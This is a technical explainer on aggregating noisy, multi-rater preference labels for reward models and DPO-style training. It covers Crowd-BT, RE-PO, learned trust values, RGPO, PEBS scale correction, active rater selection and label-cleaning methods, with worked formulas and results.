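4. Put each rater's discrimination into the Bradley–Terry formula. The best-fitting gap is then +0.47, the value of $d$ that maximizes

$$\ln\sigma(2d)+2\ln\sigma(-0.5d)$$

All four methods favor A. The third counts the strong rater's label several times but still assigns every rater the same probability of picking A. The fourth assigns a 72% probability to the strong rater picking A and only 56% to each weak rater, so two weak votes for B are unsurprising even if A is slightly better.

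The fourth method also makes a trusted rater's mistakes more harmful. If A and B have equal scores, a strong rater's label has four times as much effect on the gap between them as a weak rater's. If A is ahead by 3 and a rater clicks on B by accident, the strong rater's mistake has almost five times as much effect as the weak rater's.

### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed an early model that estimates the items' scores and the raters' reliability together. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a probability $q_j$ of reporting the choice that the Bradley–Terry model would produce. Otherwise the rater reports the opposite:

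$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ prefers } A)=q_j\,\sigma(d)+(1-q_j)\,\sigma(-d)$$

A $q$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 describes a rater who guesses, and 0 describes a rater who reverses every choice. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) instead multiplies the score gap by each rater's own number, as in the example with three raters.

The two formulas differ most on easy comparisons. When the gap is 1, a rater with a $q$ of 0.8 picks the better reply 64% of the time, and so does a rater with a discrimination of 0.57. At a gap of 5, the first rater is right 80% of the time and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes misclick or don't read, since they make those mistakes on easy pairs too, while the discrimination formula suits careful raters who can't see small differences. A few easy gold items would show which kind of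 rater a developer has.

Both models need protection against sparse data. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes the method used in Crowd-BT, which adds an imaginary item. An imaginary perfect rater compares this item with each real item twice, preferring each once. This stops an item that won its only comparison from getting an infinite score. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes each rater's quality.

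### Learning whom to trust from single labels

Crowd-BT scores a fixed list of items, but a reward model has to score replies that nobody has rated. Replacing the list of scores with a neural network solves this. Each comparison then needs only one rater, because the network's prediction can be used to check the label.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use this idea to train language models. If $p$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a rater's choice, and $\eta$ is the rater's estimated reliability, then the probability that the label is correct is

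$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.9, the probability $w$ that the label is correct is 97%. If the model gives their choice a probability of 0.1, $w$ falls to 31%, and training then pushes the model mostly toward the other response. The rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of their labels, and the two steps repeat, as in the EM algorithm. At the start of training, the model gives each response a probability of 0.5, so $w$ equals the rater's assumed reliability.

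Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four training methods, including DPO, and tested it on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. The largest gain was 7.0 percentage points. They also proved that the procedure finds raters' true reliability, but only if the model already predicts true preferences perfectly. A model that has learned to favor long replies would lower its estimate of a rater's reliability if that rater didn't favor them too.

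(A related method from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates how likely each label is to be reversed from features of the comparison, not from who gave it.)

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues train an explicit reward model and learn a trust value between −1 and 1 for each rater. A rater with a trust of 0 has no influence, and the model reverses the labels of a rater with negative trust. They test the method on simulated robots, using simulated raters who each judge different pairs of attempts.

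In one task, three of the four raters were reliable and the fourth tended to prefer the worse attempt. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time when the reward model learned how much to trust each rater, and almost never when it weighted them equally. With a method that looks for suspicious labels without considering who gave them, the robot succeeded about half as often as it did with learned trust. When the fourth rater guessed instead, the robot learned with every method and the differences were smaller.

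These results depend on a reliable majority. As with the Dawid–Skene model, reversing both the scores and the estimates of who is reliable fits the labels equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start every score at zero and trust every rater equally, so the majority decides which way the scores first move, and raters who agree with those scores then gain trust. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed their preferences, but never with one reliable rater and three who reversed theirs. When it began with large random scores, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable raters.

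Hosseini and colleagues also tried Crowd-BT's formula in place of trust values on a simulated walker, with two reliable raters, two who guessed and one who reversed their preferences. The walker scored about 850 points with Crowd-BT's formula and 950 with trust values. Both formulas can describe these simulated raters exactly, so the result shows that trust values were easier to train, but not that they describe real people better.

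*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) infers one label per comparison from all the raters' answers before training a reward model. It assumes that at least 51% of raters share an understanding of what the AI should do. It also looks for groups with different aims, so a developer could examine a minority's preferences before treating them as noise.

### RGPO on real preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with human labels. Its method, RGPO, combines label inference with a weighted loss. The test used helpfulness ratings from MultiPref (10,461 comparisons by 227 raters) and from a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings (11,824 comparisons).

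RGPO first fits the Dawid–Skene model with three labels ("A is better", "B is better" and "tie"). A rater's reliability is the average of their estimated accuracy on the three kinds of comparison. In MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646 and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. In HelpSteer2, reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

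This score can undervalue decisive raters. A rater who always identifies the better reply but never calls a tie would be right on two of the three kinds of comparison and get a reliability of 0.67. But RGPO discards ties before training, so this rater's labels would be perfect for the remaining comparisons.

The model inferred ties in 29% of MultiPref comparisons and 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, while a simple vote produced ties in 12% of each. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons and 23% fewer HelpSteer2 comparisons than the ordinary methods. Huang and colleagues report that it also cut training time on MultiPref by about 19%. The smaller number of comparisons could by itself explain that reduction.

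For each remaining comparison, RGPO calculates the share $p$ of votes for one reply, counting each vote in proportion to the rater's reliability and ignoring ties. It then measures how divided the raters are and turns this into a weight:

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),\qquad s=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\tanh(1-H)\big)$$

$H$ is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. The weight multiplies the comparison's DPO penalty:

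$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\ln P(\text{chosen}_i\text{ preferred to rejected}_i)$$

Suppose one rater with a reliability of 0.8 prefers A and two with reliabilities of 0.6 prefer B. A's share of the total reliability is 0.8/2.0, or 40%, so $H$ is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51. A unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88. Under this formula, a completely split comparison still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

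Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how much RGPO changed each result, in percentage points. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the AI judge's preference for long replies. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 difficult requests.

| Training data and method | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
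|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | +2.8 | +2.9 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | +2.8 | +1.5 | +7.0 | +2.4 |
| MultiPref, IPO | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | +3.0 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | +11.7 | +20.0 | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | +0.1 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +2.1 |

RGPO also slightly lowered two of Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 results on HelpSteer2 that were not adjusted for length. Of all 36 results, 32 improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO.

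The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse. Ordinary SimPO on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama's Arena-Hard result from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the result was 26.1%, still well below the original. Five of the six models trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO did worse than the original model on at least one of the two benchmarks in the table. A developer might have done as well by not training those five on this data at all.

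#### Which part of RGPO helps?

Huang and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, using DPO, Llama and MultiPref:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighted loss only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Filtering by stated confidence | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Inferring the labels produced most of the gain, and the weighted loss alone had almost no effect. Another test also casts doubt on the weights. Changing one setting made them nearly equal (0.50 to 0.66) and produced the best AlpacaEval 2 result, 39.1%, though Arena-Hard fell to 45.2%. Results for intermediate values of that setting rose and fell without a clear pattern, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

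The last row uses the confidence that MultiPref's raters reported in their own labels. They were "absolutely confident" in 69% of labels and "fairly confident" in 27%. Huang and colleagues removed the other 1,712 of the 41,844 labels. Removing them produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth on AlpacaEval 2.

The researchers conclude that RGPO does more than remove doubtful cases. But the confidence filter removed only 4% of labels, while RGPO set aside an extra 17% of comparisons as ties. A fairer test would remove the same number of comparisons with each method. Stated confidence is also different from estimated reliability, because a good rater can be unsure about a close pair. A developer could use both, after checking each rater's confidence as OpenAI did for its summaries.

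#### Limits of the RGPO study

The study tests reliability weights on DPO and its variants and doesn't train a separate reward model. The weights might have a different effect on a reward model that scores millions of new replies.

HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated all the first ratings as one person's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on, which produced six imaginary raters. These raters differed in how high they scored and how far apart they placed two replies. But replies received different numbers of ratings, so the later imaginary raters cover a different set of replies from the earlier ones, and a developer can't use the estimates to decide which people to trust.

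The language models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters in each. Both benchmarks use AI judges, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that people would prefer the new replies, or that the method found the best raters.

### Correcting each rater's scale

Some raters use the scale differently without being less reliable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the reward model as it is and adds a correction for each rater. If $r$ is the reward model's score for a reply, the predicted rating from rater $j$ is

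$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j r+\beta_j$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ is how much the rating rises for each extra point of reward, and $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the rater is overall. With only a few ratings per person, both estimates are unsteady, so PEBS pulls them toward the group's average. For the slope,

$$\hat\alpha_j=\omega_j\,\alpha_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha^{\text{group}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

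$\tau^2$ measures how much true slopes vary between raters, and $V_j$ measures the uncertainty in rater $j$'s estimate. If the group's slope is 10, rater $j$'s estimate is 16, $\tau^2$ is 9 and $V_j$ is 27, then $\omega_j$ is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 11.5. With four times as many ratings, $V_j$ falls to 6.75 and the corrected slope rises to 13.4.

Raj compared using one correction for everybody with using a separate correction for each person, based on 1,394 PRISM participants' scores out of 100. With the single correction, predictions of new ratings had a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate corrections reduced it to 23.7, and pulling them toward the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% less than with the single correction. The reduction was 7.6% when Raj tested only on each person's latest ratings. On PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.7%.

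Most of this gain comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Correcting only $\beta$ reduced the error by 7.5% on PRISM, compared with 0.7% for correcting only the slope. Correcting $\beta$ helps even when the reward model's scores are randomly shuffled, so the improvement is weak evidence that the reward model captures anyone's preferences.

PEBS can't change which of two replies a rater should prefer. If the slope is positive, multiplying both scores by it and adding the same number leaves their order unchanged. Raj proves this and confirms it on PRISM, where the reward model picked the preferred reply in 68.3% of pairs with or without the correction. (One person in the group had a slightly negative slope, but it made no difference.)

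The correction can still matter when training uses the size of the score gap. It lowered the average Bradley–Terry penalty by 5.7%, but the gain came from a minority of unusual raters, and the penalty for the typical pair hardly changed. In one experiment, a language model trained on uncorrected rewards got worse as it moved away from its starting point, while one trained on corrected rewards did not.

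Raj also used corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy at predicting other people's choices rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But when one person judged both replies in a pair, correcting the scores doesn't change which reply scores higher. The gain may therefore come from replacing the raters' labels with the reward model's rather than from PEBS.

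PEBS made some predictions of HelpSteer2's coherence scores worse. In these tests, Raj grouped scores by prompt, not by rater. The correction reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When Raj trained the same models to score wordiness instead, correcting their predictions of coherence reduced the error by 42% to 43% for all four. The failures seem to depend on the combination of model and training target, so a developer should test the correction on held-out ratings before using it.

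The correction also requires at least five ratings from each person. With about three, it made predictions worse than treating everyone alike. On MultiPref, where raters chose from ordered categories, it improved predictions by only 0.5%. Pulling the estimates toward the average hurt 28% of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether people from minority groups are among them.

### Choosing whom to ask

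Developers can also use reliability estimates to choose which rater to ask for a label. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) presents a method that picks the rater whose next answer should most improve the reward estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes newer methods that choose the comparison and the rater together.

The best rater for a comparison isn't always the one with the highest discrimination. A standard measure of how much a label reveals about the score gap $d$ is

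$$I=a_j^2\,p(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(a_jd)$$

When the gap between two replies is 0, a rater with a discrimination of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with 0.5, but when the gap is 3, the weaker rater provides nearly four times as much as the stronger one. At a gap of 3, the stronger rater almost always picks the better reply, which confirms which reply is better but gives little information about how much better it is. The weaker rater picks the better reply 82% of the time at a gap of 3 and 62% at a gap of 1, so repeated answers from that rater can be used to estimate the size of the gap.

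*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a system needs to know how much better one option is than another. The system recommends conferences to a student by asking professors which kinds of papers are more relevant. Papers on applications are worth more to the student than papers on benchmarks, but the best conference depends on how much more. If a professor always ranks the two correctly, the system can't learn the size of the difference from those answers.

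The argument has practical limits. One professor in the example has a discrimination of only 0.01, so telling the two cases apart from that professor's answers would take tens of thousands of comparisons. The argument also assumes that weak raters err more on close pairs, which isn't true of people who click at random, so their answers reveal nothing about the size of a gap.

At each step, Freedman and colleagues' method either selects someone to question or acts on the information it already has. In 25 simulated runs on each of 20 versions of the conference problem, choosing which professor to ask led to better recommendations than asking one at random. With random professors, the system usually failed to find the best conference. The example has three kinds of papers and three professors, who share the same view of what is relevant, so the results don't show how well the method would work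 for chatbot replies.

For a developer with ordinary preference data, the simplest use of this research is to send close comparisons to the most discriminating raters. The reward model's current scores can show which comparisons are likely to be close.

### Cleaning labels without knowing the raters

Many public datasets don't show who gave each label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning such data. Some use a language model to check the labels, others use reward models, and the rest apply simple rules, such as keeping only complex prompts. Depending on the method, the developer removes the suspicious comparisons or reverses their labels.

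They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets, before and after cleaning, and had a separate reward model score the results. The most successful method asks six public reward models about each comparison and removes it if more than half disagree with the label. The table compares this with reversing the same labels:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove labels | Reverse labels |
|---|---|---|---|
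| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspicious labels improved the score on all four datasets, while reversing them lowered it on three. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the suspicious comparisons in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any details about them. Both replies to such a prompt may be unfit to learn from, so reversing the label doesn't help. Yeh and Li also found that some of the suspicious labels were correct. Methods like RE-PO and trust values call for caution because they can reverse labels too.

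Removing more data didn't reliably help. Yeh and Li varied the amount removed for two methods and suggest that 20% to 30% works best. But by the reward model's scores, the best amount ranged from 10% to 40% depending on the dataset and method. On UltraFeedback, one method did worse than no cleaning at every amount tested, and its results got worse as it removed more.

Training on only the 6,000 most complex prompts beat training on the full set for three of the four datasets, though the difference on HelpSteer2 was negligible. Choosing better prompts may therefore help as much as choosing better labels.

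Yeh and Li had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't count how many good labels each method threw away. A committee of reward models may also have an advantage when another reward model judges the outcome, because the models could favor the same kinds of responses. The best method overall still reduced the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31 when used with a training method called CPO.

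### Fewer good labels or more labels?

The choice depends on how bad the weaker raters are. Under Crowd-BT, the information in a label on a close comparison is proportional to $(2q-1)^2$. One label from a rater with $q = 0.9$ is worth 16 from a rater with $q = 0.6$, but fewer than three from a rater with $q = 0.75$.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels, half of them from raters with a $q$ of 0.9. The table shows how many labels from perfect raters would be equally informative:

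| The other raters' $q$ | Equal weights | Drop the weaker half | Best possible weights | Replace the weaker half's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 250 | 320 | 340 | 640 |
| 0.75 | 423 | 320 | 445 | 640 |

In this example, dropping the weaker raters helps if their $q$ is below about 0.67, which is closer to guessing, and hurts if it is higher. The best weights improve on the better of the two simple options by only 5% or 6%, even though the calculation assumes that the developer knows every $q$ exactly. Paying good raters to replace the weak labels helps far more than dropping or weighting raters.

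This small advantage for weighting fits the RGPO results. It may also help explain why leaving out the weaker of OpenAI's remaining raters didn't improve its reward model for summaries.

The table also assumes that the weaker raters' mistakes are random. This mattered for Hosseini and colleagues' simulated walker. With two reliable raters and three who guessed, the walker scored only 263 after 500 comparisons but did well after 3,000 to 5,000. When most of the raters who weren't guessing reversed their preferences, extra comparisons didn't bring the same improvement. A smaller set of careful labels can also be better than a larger, less careful set if the weaker raters share a bias.

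Estimating reliability also requires extra labels. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, giving 41,844 labels in total, and every method that Huang and colleagues compared on it used those repeated judgments. A developer with the same budget could instead collect one label on each of 41,844 different pairs. Comparing RGPO with a model trained on those pairs would show whether the repeated labels were worth paying for.
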